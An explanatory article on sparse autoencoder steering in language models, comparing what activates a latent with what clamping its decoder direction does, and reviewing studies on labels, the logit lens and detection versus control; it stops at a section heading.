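# Input features and output features in sparse autoencoder steering

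## What are the two sides of a sparse autoencoder latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The SAE reconstructs each vector as a sum of a few parts chosen from thousands or millions. Each part belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Most papers call it a "feature", but that word also names the concept the latent is supposed to represent, and the two can differ. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it, which gives labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "brain sciences". They also steer with latents by forcing one to a high value while the model writes, hoping to turn the text toward the labeled concept. This sometimes works, but often the text barely changes or the model repeats one word.

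Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give a pair of examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Latent 9508 at layer 8 is strongly active on the word "primary". They gave the model the opening "She saw a" and turned this latent up in steps. At the low setting the model went on about a woman dressed in black, and at the medium setting about a teacher. At the high setting it wrote "school school school" and kept going, with one "education" and two instances of "primary" along the way. Their reading is that the model was continuing as if the previous word had been "primary", which fits. (They put the teacher down as no steering effect. That is debatable, since a teacher is not far from a primary school, but she is hardly the concept "primary" either.)

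Latent 8827 at layer 22 behaves differently. The token it most directly promotes is "hair", and with the same opening and a well-chosen setting the model produced a "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". The prose is odd, but it is a sentence about hair. At a low setting the model writes about the woman in black again, and at a high one it writes only "hair hair hair". A high enough setting ruins the text with either latent, but latent 8827 has a range in between where the model writes more or less normally about the concept, which latent 9508 seems to lack.

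Arad and colleagues call latent 9508 an input feature, meaning a latent that mainly tracks patterns in the text the model reads. They call latent 8827 an output feature, meaning that clamping it (holding it at a high value) affects the text the model writes in a way a person can understand. They give every latent a score for each role, and a latent can score high on both or neither. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it is evidence of little more than the existence of both kinds.

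### The residual stream and the unembedding

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

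This additive structure makes steering possible. If an experimenter adds a vector to the stream at layer 8, the sum includes it just as it includes the vectors that the layers added, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

The unembedding, at the end of the stream, is a matrix $W_U$ that turns the final vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming from its name that this matrix undoes the embedding. They consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. This model has to predict the next token from the current one alone, so the two matrices together can at best encode which tokens tend to follow which. In larger models, the same direct path still seems to carry such facts, for instance that "Obama" often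 comes after "Barack".

So even in the simplest case, the vector for having just read a word differs from the vector that makes the model write that word. The model may well predict "school" after "primary" in the same way as "Obama" after "Barack", but seventeen more layers act on the residual stream after layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, and the direct path is only one of the routes through them.

### One latent, two vectors

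Let $x$ be the residual vector at one layer and one token position. An SAE computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

Here $a$ is the list of latent activations, most of them zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$. The two matrices and the two bias vectors are learned in training. The function $\sigma$ keeps activations from going negative. Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models, uses JumpReLU for $\sigma$. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it reaches a threshold learned for that latent in training, and otherwise sets it to zero.

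The same equations are more revealing one latent at a time:

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The encoder direction $w_i$ is a row of the encoder matrix, and it determines when latent $i$ is active and how strongly. The decoder direction $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix, and it is what latent $i$ contributes to the reconstruction. The latent's activation $a_i$, a single number, is the only connection between the two directions.

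An SAE is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few latents active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest had about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part of $x$ that an SAE fails to reconstruct, called the reconstruction error, will matter for clamping. Neither part of the training objective involves the next token. Decoder directions are learned because they help reconstruct $x$, and any effect they have on the model's output is incidental.

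A latent's encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ need not be the same, or even nearly so, as a toy case in two dimensions shows. Suppose that activations are sums of two overlapping decoder directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the first latent used $d_1$ as its encoder direction, its value would be 0.6 on an activation that contained only $d_2$. The encoder direction $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this, because its product with $d_1$ is 1 and its product with $d_2$ is 0. But the cosine between $w_1$ and $d_1$ is 0.8, because the second component of $w_1$ serves only to cancel $d_2$. A real SAE has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, so overlaps of this kind are unavoidable.

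Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as discriminative and the decoder as generative. They do not expect encoder directions to represent concepts cleanly, for much the same reason as in the toy case, and they treat the decoder direction as what a latent represents. This is also the common choice in the field, although it does not quite fit how the field labels latents.

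### Labels come from activating texts

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls the standard labelling method MaxAct. Researchers run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and record how active each latent is on each token. For each latent, they then pick some examples, mostly those with the highest activations, and often a few from lower in the range. A second language model, the explainer, receives these examples with the activations marked and writes a short description. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such descriptions for a great many latents, and a researcher who wants to steer toward "hair" typically starts by searching them.

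Every step here concerns $a_i$, and so the encoder direction rather than the decoder direction. A label from MaxAct is a hypothesis about what activates a latent, and it may be an excellent one. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker activations included related landmarks and other bridges. They also distinguished the claim that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active from the claim that intervening on the latent produces the relevant behaviour. Evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other, and a label is evidence only for the first.

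Another weakness is that the label depends on which text the researchers ran. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that different datasets can yield inconsistent descriptions of the same unit. A latent that never activates on the sampled text gets no description. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65% of the latents did not activate on a sample of ten million tokens.

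The two sides can also differ without either being wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a latent that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplify it, the model's output moves toward war. Taken alone, each description is misleading. Put together they make sense, since the latent promotes "war" in the settings where English speaks of a trade war or a bidding war. Someone who steered with it on the strength of the label "business competition" would be surprised by the result. (Labels written from a latent's effects, which they call output-centric, are their proposed remedy.)

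### The logit lens on a decoder direction

There is a cheap way to look at the decoder side without running the model on any text. Take the decoder direction $d$ of a latent, apply the model's final normalisation to it, and multiply by the unembedding:

$$\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(d)$$

The logit lens treats $d$ as though it were the entire final residual vector and computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting these numbers gives the tokens that $d$ would promote most. Researchers first used the technique on the model's own intermediate vectors, but the calculation doesn't depend on where the vector came from. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 tokens for each latent as its lens tokens. For latent 8827, the first five are all forms of "hair", including capitalised and plural forms and forms with a leading space. For latent 9508, they are five spellings of "primary".

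The justification is that the residual stream is additive. If no later layer responded to $d$, it would reach the end unchanged and change the logits in proportion to $W_U d$, apart from the rescaling that the normalisation applies to the whole vector. The lens calculates only this direct effect and leaves out everything later layers do in response to $d$. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, that means ignoring three layers for a latent at layer 22 and seventeen for a latent at layer 8. The normalisation also discards the length of $d$, so the list ranks tokens but doesn't show how strongly one would have to clamp the latent for them to appear.

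Researchers disagree about how much such a list shows. EleutherAI, a research group, computes nearly the same product in its labelling pipeline and writes that the top tokens "capture a feature's causal effects". Arad and colleagues treat the list as a faithful explanation of the latent's role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also use the lens, but they call it correlative and contrast it with methods that change an activation and record what the model does. Their description is more accurate. The "primary" latent is a small counterexample to the stronger claims, since its lens tokens are all "primary" but the model's output was nearly all "school". Lens tokens are a prediction of what clamping will do, and testing that prediction requires running the model.

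### Clamping a latent

To clamp a latent, an experimenter interrupts the model at one layer, edits the residual vector, and lets the run continue. A later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), gives the procedure in an appendix, and Jørgensen and Hansen write it out in symbols:

1. Run the SAE on $x$ to get the activations $a$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
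3. Replace the activation $a_i$ of the chosen latent with a fixed value $\alpha$, and leave every other activation alone.
4. Decode the edited activations and add $e$ back.
5. Pass the result to the next layer in place of $x$.

Nearly everything cancels. The new vector is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - a_i)\,d_i$$

which is the old vector plus some amount of the decoder direction. The encoder direction has dropped out, except that it fixes how active the latent already was. So the label describes what $w_i$ responds to, while the push on the model comes from $d_i$, and an experimenter who picks a latent by its label and then clamps it is relying on the two to agree.

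Arad and colleagues use a slightly different rule. They raise the activation instead of fixing it:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{max}$$

$a_{max}$ is the largest activation that any latent has on the current prompt, and $s$ is the steering factor, for which they tried twelve values between 0.2 and 20. They then decode the edited activations and pass the result, $W_{dec}\,\tilde{a} + b_{dec}$, to the rest of the model. As they state the rule, they do not add the reconstruction error back. The model therefore runs on the SAE's approximation of its state plus the steering change, so even a factor of zero would change its behaviour somewhat. The "optimal" setting for the "hair" latent is the factor with the best ratio of lens tokens in the text to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

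Other studies skip the SAE during the run and add the decoder direction to the residual stream. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales $d_i$ to length one, multiplies it by a coefficient $c$, and adds it at every token position in both the prompt and the generated text. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) likewise adjusts the activations by a coefficient times the decoder vector. Given the cancellation above, this closely resembles clamping with the error restored, except that the added amount is the same at every token, whereas clamping adds less where the latent is already active.

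What does vary a good deal is the unit in which each study measures its push:

| Work | What it does | Unit of strength | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Sets the activation | Multiples of the latent's own maximum in the SAE's training data, typically −10 to 10 | Kept |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Set the activation | Raw activation, 100 to 575 | Kept |
| Arad and colleagues | Raise the activation | Multiples of the largest activation on the prompt, 0.2 to 20 in the main experiments | Dropped |
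| *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* | Adds the direction | Length of the added vector | Unaffected, as the run bypasses the SAE |

A factor of 10 in one row is therefore not comparable to a factor of 10 in another. On the scale used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, interesting results usually required values outside the range the latent reached in the training data, and the right value differed between latents. Around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The size of an added vector is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector already in the stream. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the residual vectors of a Qwen model had a mean length of about 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the generated text. A coefficient of 1,000 is therefore a moderate change while the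 model reads the prompt, but longer than the average existing vector while it writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid the problem of units by adjusting the clamping value for each latent until the next-token distribution has moved by a set amount, so that weak and strong latents are compared at the same size of effect.

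## How well does what activates a latent predict what clamping it does?

Anyone who clamps a latent because of its label assumes that the label describes what activates the latent, and that what activates the latent is related to how its decoder direction affects the output. Steering can fail if either assumption is wrong, and a study that finds a label useless for steering doesn't necessarily show which one was.

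### Labels for single neurons

The question predates most work on SAEs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These neurons are units in the feed-forward part of the model's own layers, so no SAE was involved. GPT-4 wrote each label from texts that activated the neuron, much as in MaxAct. It then predicted the neuron's activations on ten passages from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

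Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were about the top 0.6% of all labels, so the sample favored the labels. The first half of the test covered only activations. GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence, and Huang and colleagues recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fit the label. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of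 Independence.

That is much better than chance, since the same labels scored zero when paired with random neurons, but much worse than a score of 0.8 suggests. The score is misleading because five of the ten passages contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but a random passage hardly ever contains "2001", so the label can still get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the correlation between the original score and success in the new test was −0.1.

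The second half of the test was about causes. It used tasks that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept in the label, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". For each pair of prompts, the procedure was:

1. Run the model on a source prompt that names a different country, and record the values of some chosen neurons.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but give those neurons the recorded values.
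3. Count a success if the model now gives the answer to the source prompt.

Other tasks involved converting miles to kilometres, comparing years and putting verbs into the past tense. Huang and colleagues chose neurons by how highly a label naming the concept scored, at random, or by measured activation (high on the relevant tokens and low on the rest). They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons under study. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons with number labels beat random ones but did far worse than those chosen by measured activation. In the first layer, the top 20% by measured activation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

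In this experiment, the first bet was mainly the one that failed. What activated the neurons was a good guide to which of them mattered, but GPT-4's description of what activated them was a poor guide. The usual summary of the paper, that labels of this kind have "little to no causal efficacy", is also true, but it makes this easy to miss.

The result applies only partly to steering. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer. Their effects came from changing hundreds of neurons at a time, whereas an experimenter who steers with an SAE usually clamps one latent. The swap also tests whether the model uses the country information in these neurons to work out a capital, rather than whether turning the same neurons up would make the model write about Canada, which is more relevant to steering.

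### Scoring a latent by its effects

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) raised the same concern for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Most of the paper is about writing labels from activating text and testing them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels, using 40 passages per latent. In one test, fuzzing, a language model is given a label and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Fuzzing seems to be a decent measure of how well a label fits the activations. Over 81 labels, it had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, the best of the five measures compared.

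Some latents did badly on such tests mainly because the inputs that activated them had no simple description, rather than because of the explainer. When Paulo and colleagues activated latent 157 at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, the model wrote words associated with reputation. But the latent's label scored 0.6 on a test of telling active passages from inactive ones, where guessing would score about 0.5 with equal numbers of each. They called such latents output features, in much the same sense as Arad and colleagues did later.

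The "reputation" latent is active where the likely next words have to do with reputation. This describes its input, but circularly, because it refers to the output. A description that didn't mention the output would have to list all the kinds of sentence that lead up to such words. As Paulo and colleagues put it, the explainer would have to approximate everything the model computes before layer 32. To describe the effect, it only has to notice that many of the words concern reputation.

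To measure how describable an effect is, they introduced intervention scoring:

1. Take a prompt $x$ and let the model continue it twice, once normally (text $g$) and once with the intervention on the latent (text $i$).
2. Have an explainer model write a description $z$ of what the intervention does.
3. Have a scorer, which is another language model, compute the log-probability of $z$ after reading $i$, and again after reading $g$.
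4. Subtract the second from the first, and average over prompts.

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

If the description is "words about reputation" and the altered text contains many such words, the scorer assigns the description a higher probability after that text than after the normal one, and $S$ is positive. $S$ is about zero for a description that fits both texts equally well, however accurate the description is.

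Almost any latent would look easy to describe if the intervention were strong enough to make the model repeat one word, as in "hair hair hair". Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at equal strength, defined as the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's normal next-token distribution and the altered one. However, $S$ doesn't account for fluency, so a latent could score well and still be useless for steering.

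The intervention scores passed two sanity checks at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised one, especially at greater strength, and the explainer's descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled among latents. Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between the latents' intervention and fuzzing scores, meaning that latents whose activations were harder to describe had effects that were, on average, a little easier to describe.

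The two scores rate different descriptions of each latent, one written from its activations and one from its interventions. The experiment did not test whether the activation label fit the altered text, so the correlation does not show that activation labels mispredict effects. A latent could have an excellent label of each kind, both naming the same concept, and the correlation would not reveal it. The correlation does show that a clean activation label is no sign that clamping the latent will have a clean effect, at least at this one fairly late layer (Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers). Researchers often filter latents by label quality before trying to steer with them. On this evidence, the filter does not help with steering and may remove some of the best candidates.

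### Latents that predict wrong answers

Another test is to take latents whose activations predict something about the model's behaviour and see whether changing them changes that behaviour. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did this for mistakes in multiple-choice questions, using eight datasets and two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 1B (layers 17 and 22) and Gemma 3 4B (layers 22 and 29). Unlike with free text, the effect of an edit can be measured with a single number, which they call the margin. It is the logit of the right answer letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

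A simple classifier using up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt predicted errors on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

To find individual latents worth testing, Nourbakhsh and colleagues started with 81,304 that carried some predictive weight, counting each model, layer and SAE size separately. Many of these tracked the format more than the error. For instance, they were more active when the right answer was A, or when the prompt used one template rather than another. The researchers removed latents that depended strongly on format, were too rarely active, were almost always active, or were inconsistent across datasets. This left 2,205, of which they kept the best 300.

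The last filter looked at the decoder side. For each latent they computed

$$C = A\, d \cdot (u_{right} - u_{wrong})$$

where $A$ is the latent's activation, $d$ its decoder direction, and $u_{right}$ and $u_{wrong}$ the rows of the unembedding for the two answer letters. This is the logit lens narrowed down to two tokens. Latents with large values passed, which left 55 for the main tests. These latents had therefore not qualified on activations alone. Their decoder directions also had to point noticeably toward one of the answers.

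Nourbakhsh and colleagues set a latent's activation to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They did this on up to ten test prompts per setting where the latent was active. Across the tokens of the question and the answer options, they made 41,280 edits on 8,256 latent-prompt pairs. The edits changed a wrong answer to a right one in 35 cases, a right answer to a wrong one in 36, and one wrong answer to another in 31.

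The counts are of edits and pairs rather than latents, so we cannot tell exactly how many of the 55 latents ever changed an answer. But the 35 repairs came from only 14 pairs, so at most 14 latents repaired anything at these positions, and each of those did so on very few prompts.

The comparison with random latents is more favourable to the selected latents. The selected latents turned 0.189% of initially wrong answers into right ones, compared with 0.058% for random active latents. This difference of about 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26) is probably real. The selected latents also moved the margin further, by 0.187 on average against 0.146. Adjusting for the size and context of the edit removes about half of this advantage, and the rest could be chance. For edits to the answer options alone, most of the advantage remains after the adjustment and is clearly above zero.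 At the last token of the prompt, however, random latents moved the margin further than the selected ones (0.237 against 0.154).

That last result is odd, because the decoder filter ought to work best at the last token. The model's answer is computed from the vector at that position, so adding $d$ there changes the answer logits directly. Adding it at a word in the question changes them only if later layers carry the change to the final position, and $C$ contains no information about whether they will. Perhaps the format filter removed the latents that have the largest effects at the last token. Latents chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting hallucinations, give some support to this idea. They moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about ten times as much as the selected latents, and 95.5% of them failed the format filter in every setting where the method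 had picked them. They were also active on 58% of instances, against about 0.13% for the others. However, they didn't repair detectably more answers than the selected or the random latents.

The audit is good evidence against the hope that errors can be fixed by editing the latents that predict them. A latent that is active when the model is unsure may be an accurate sign of trouble, but there is no reason to expect that turning it down will supply the missing fact. The classifier with HalluSAE's latents also reached 0.775, only slightly above the 0.761 average for classifiers with random active latents. The audit is weaker evidence about latents for ordinary concepts like "hair", whose labels at least name something the model could be made to write.

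### Directions for detecting and directions for steering

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) comes closer to that case. Drechsel and Herbold note that AxBench, an earlier benchmark that rates both detection and steering, had already indicated that good detection does not guarantee good steering. To find out what makes the difference, they built several directions for each concept from the same examples and scored every direction on both detection and steering. They covered 15 tasks and ten models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen-3.5-9B.

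Every task consists of contrasts, in which one context has two possible next words. After a sentence about Carl looking around the room, the next word might be "he" or "she". The simplest method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), puts each word into the text, records the residual vector at that word, and averages the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(h_i(\text{she}) - h_i(\text{he})\big)$$

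A second method, CAGA, uses gradients in place of the vectors themselves. It stops just before the word and computes how a small change to the residual vector would change the model's loss on "she" and on "he". The difference between these two gradients is, up to its sign,

$$\nabla_h \log \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}$$

which is the direction that most quickly makes "she" more likely relative to "he". A third method, CGA, does the same with the model's weights and edits those instead of the residual stream. Three further methods replace the average with a small trained encoder and decoder.

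For the SAEs, Drechsel and Herbold picked latents by activation alone. They ranked each latent by its mean activation on the concept, minus its mean on the rival concepts, minus the absolute value of its mean on neutral text. They then kept the layer with the best detection on validation data. This is roughly like searching for a label and clamping the top result, but it uses measured activations instead of labels, so it tests only whether what activates a latent predicts what clamping it does.

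The detection score is the lowest of up to four measures of how well the direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, so one low measure is enough to make the score low. The intervention score is the average of how much the target word's probability rises when they push toward the concept and how much it falls when they push away. They allowed only pushes that kept a measure of general language modelling at 99% or more of its normal value, which rules out pushes that make the model repeat a word, as in "hair hair hair".

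Averaged over all models and tasks, CAA was best at detection and CGA was best at intervention. CAGA's intervention score was about twice CAA's, although both methods add a vector to the residual stream. SAE latents scored below CAA on detection and last on intervention, with a mean intervention score of 0.050, or five percentage points of probability. The table shows how the results for Gemma-2-2B varied across eight of the tasks, with detection first and intervention second in each cell, both multiplied by 100.

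| Task | CAA | CAGA | CGA | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" | 100.0 / 2.2 | 100.0 / 7.7 | 99.8 / 43.9 | 98.4 / 28.0 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 90.4 / 0.5 | 91.2 / 2.6 | 99.1 / 3.5 | 59.5 / 0.9 |
| Singular or plural pronoun | 100.0 / 2.0 | 89.3 / 6.9 | 96.3 / 4.5 | 71.5 / 7.6 |
| Religion | 98.5 / 3.7 | 89.9 / 15.1 | 91.6 / 8.8 | 80.3 / 9.1 |
| Country of a city | 100.0 / 15.8 | 100.0 / 19.9 | 81.2 / 20.5 | 74.6 / 9.5 |
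| Language of the text | 98.7 / 0.4 | 65.2 / 0.4 | 53.7 / 1.0 | 97.9 / 0.2 |
| Value stored under a key | 99.6 / 0.3 | 96.0 / 34.7 | 99.9 / 42.1 | 100.0 / 1.6 |
| Which of two people receives something | 100.0 / 13.8 | 98.1 / 18.5 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.8 / 3.6 |

CAA is the clearest case of a method that detects a concept without controlling the output. On five of the eight tasks, its direction separates the concept almost perfectly but moves the probability of the word by less than four points. For language, this is probably because of the task, since no method in the table moves the probability by more than one point. Another task is to recall the value stored under a key (the model reads "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 =" and has to continue with "white"). The task doesn't explain CAA's weak effect there, since CGA moves the probability by 42 points and CAA by 0.3.

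The average intervention score for SAEs here is 7.6, which is above CAA's 4.8 and doesn't fit well with last place overall. One reason may be that Drechsel and Herbold tested SAE latents slightly differently. For most tasks, they measured the push toward a concept on sentences where a rival word was correct, but for SAE latents they used sentences where the target word was already correct and often had less room to rise. The paper's SAE figures are also inconsistent. For "he" or "she" on Pythia-70M, the latent's intervention score is 13.1 in this comparison and 7.8 in the complete results, while the figures for CAA and CGA match. On the key task, the SAE detection score is 100.0 in the first table and 59 in the second. In the complete results, the latent for that task separates lists of keys and values from ordinary prose almost perfectly but is poor at telling the right value from the wrong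 one. The 100.0 for Gemma-2-2B on that task may well have the same explanation, in which case the latent detects only lists of keys and values.

The comparison between activations and gradients also favors gradients. CAGA and CGA build their directions from the gradient of the target word's probability, and the intervention score is the change in that same probability. Their win is therefore unsurprising, though it was not guaranteed, since a gradient describes only very small changes and the test uses larger ones on new sentences. The score also covers only a single word, so it doesn't show whether these directions would produce good longer text. The result for CAA is more informative. Its directions are about as well separated as they could be but steer very little, which shows that a direction can be a good detector without giving much control over the output.

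These results don't show that detection and control are unrelated. That would require evidence that latents chosen for detection steer no better than latents chosen at random. Drechsel and Herbold compare SAE latents with other methods but not with random latents, so their results can't test this, although a shift of 28 points for "he" or "she" is hard to attribute to chance. The two studies that did include random units both found a connection when they used measured activations. It was strong for neurons in GPT-2 XL and weak for error latents in Gemma 3. Activations are still a good starting point for a researcher choosing among 16,000 latents, but the candidates then need to be tested.

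Where in the text one measures the activations also matters. CAA has to measure them at "he" or "she" itself, because the context before the word is the same for both, so the residual vectors there are identical and there is no difference to average. At that point, it is too late to influence which word appears. SAE latents exist before anyone chooses a contrast, so Drechsel and Herbold could also select them by their activations just before the word. A latent that does well there is active when "she" is likely to come next, much like the "reputation" latent, whereas one that does well at the word itself is active when the model has just read "she".

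Selecting latents by their activations one token earlier lowered detection on all ten models but raised the mean intervention score by half, from 0.050 to 0.075. Both versions used the same SAEs and chose latents only by what activates them, so the change of position was enough to produce the gain. The gain was large on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and absent on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and the result was still far below what the gradient methods achieved. Using up to 128 latents per concept instead of one made much less difference than changing the position.

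## Why can a latent detect a concept without producing it?

Clamping a latent adds its decoder direction to the residual stream at one layer. The model's output then depends on how all the later layers process that change, and neither the latent's label nor its lens tokens contain information about those layers.

Let $F$ be the function that turns the residual vector $x$ at the clamped layer into the logits. It covers every later layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding. If clamping raises the latent's activation by $a$, the logits change by

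$$F(x + a\,d) - F(x) \approx a\,J\,d$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction and $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $x$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per dimension of the residual stream. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes as one dimension increases. The approximation drops terms of order $a^2$ and higher, so it is accurate when $a$ is small.

Writing $J$ out shows what the logit lens ignores. Each later layer $k$ adds its own output to the stream, turning $x_k$ into $x_k + f_k(x_k)$. The Jacobian of that step is $I + A_k$, where the identity $I$ passes the vector along unchanged and $A_k$ is the layer's response to it. With $N$ for the final normalisation, the whole chain is

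$$J = W_U\,N\,(I + A_L)\cdots(I + A_{\ell+1})$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a long sum. The term made only of identities is $W_U N$, the direct path that the logit lens approximates. Every other term includes a response from at least one later layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the sum has eight terms for a latent at layer 22 and 131,072 for one at layer 8. Most of those may be tiny, but the lens is clearly a safer guess near the output. (This is the effect at the clamped token itself. Any effect on later tokens has to go through attention, so it has no direct path at all.)

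### An invented example

Suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions. Dimension 1 means "the current word is primary", and dimension 2 means "the next word is school". The unembedding turns dimension 1 into the logit for "primary" and dimension 2 into the logit for "school". A latent has the decoder direction $d = (1, 0)$. The later layers erase dimension 1 and write 0.8 of its value into dimension 2. An experimenter then raises the latent's activation by 5:

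$$\text{lens:}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{model:}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lens predicts +5 for "primary". The actual effect is +4 for "school" and nothing for "primary".

In this example, the latent passes every check that doesn't require running the later layers. It is active on "primary", so its label is right, and the lens tokens match the label. Gemma-2-2B's "primary" latent at layer 8 fits this pattern. The example is heavily simplified, since the real layers 9 to 25 may do something more complicated than erasing one direction and writing another.

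Label and lens also tend to agree in early layers partly because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. An early residual vector still contains much of the current token's embedding, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix tends to return that token. In response to the worry that the logit lens is uninterpretable in early layers, Arad and colleagues correctly point out that many latents have coherent lens tokens even at layers 0 and 1. However, those tokens can still reflect the model's input.

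### How far the approximation holds

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared first-order predictions with the effects of real interventions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each. They measured the log-probability of the right answer on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For small pushes, the median ratio of the real effect to the predicted one was 1.00 on all four models. For pushes the size of the latent's maximum activation, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

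Experimenters often steer at five or ten times the latent's maximum activation, but $a\,J\,d$ describes the effect only at lower strengths. It can explain why a moderate push moves the text toward the wrong word, but it doesn't help much in predicting the strength at which the model starts repeating itself.

Guo and colleagues also give a simple example of a perfect detector with no effect. In natural text, two dimensions always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first dimension therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not change the output. Similarly, a latent can detect a concept without producing it if its direction only correlates with the one that later layers use.

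Gemma-2-9B shows something like this when it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that ranks latents by the statistical association between their activations and the output had put one latent first for this kind of task. Setting that latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both results closely. This example was selected afterwards to show a contrast, but the aggregate results show a similar pattern. For latents with large regression slopes between activation and output, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the real effect of a small push, depending on the model.

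Their paper also proves that activation data cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Natural text shows how the model behaves only on the activations it produces. If an intervention points outside the span of the differences between those activations, two models could agree on all the data and still respond to it in opposite ways. The proof is correct, but the limitation is less serious than it sounds. In their evaluation, nearly all of the typical intervention lay outside that span, but each group had at most eleven prompts, whose differences can span at most ten dimensions. With a large corpus, much less would lie outside.

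### Replacing the logit lens with an average Jacobian

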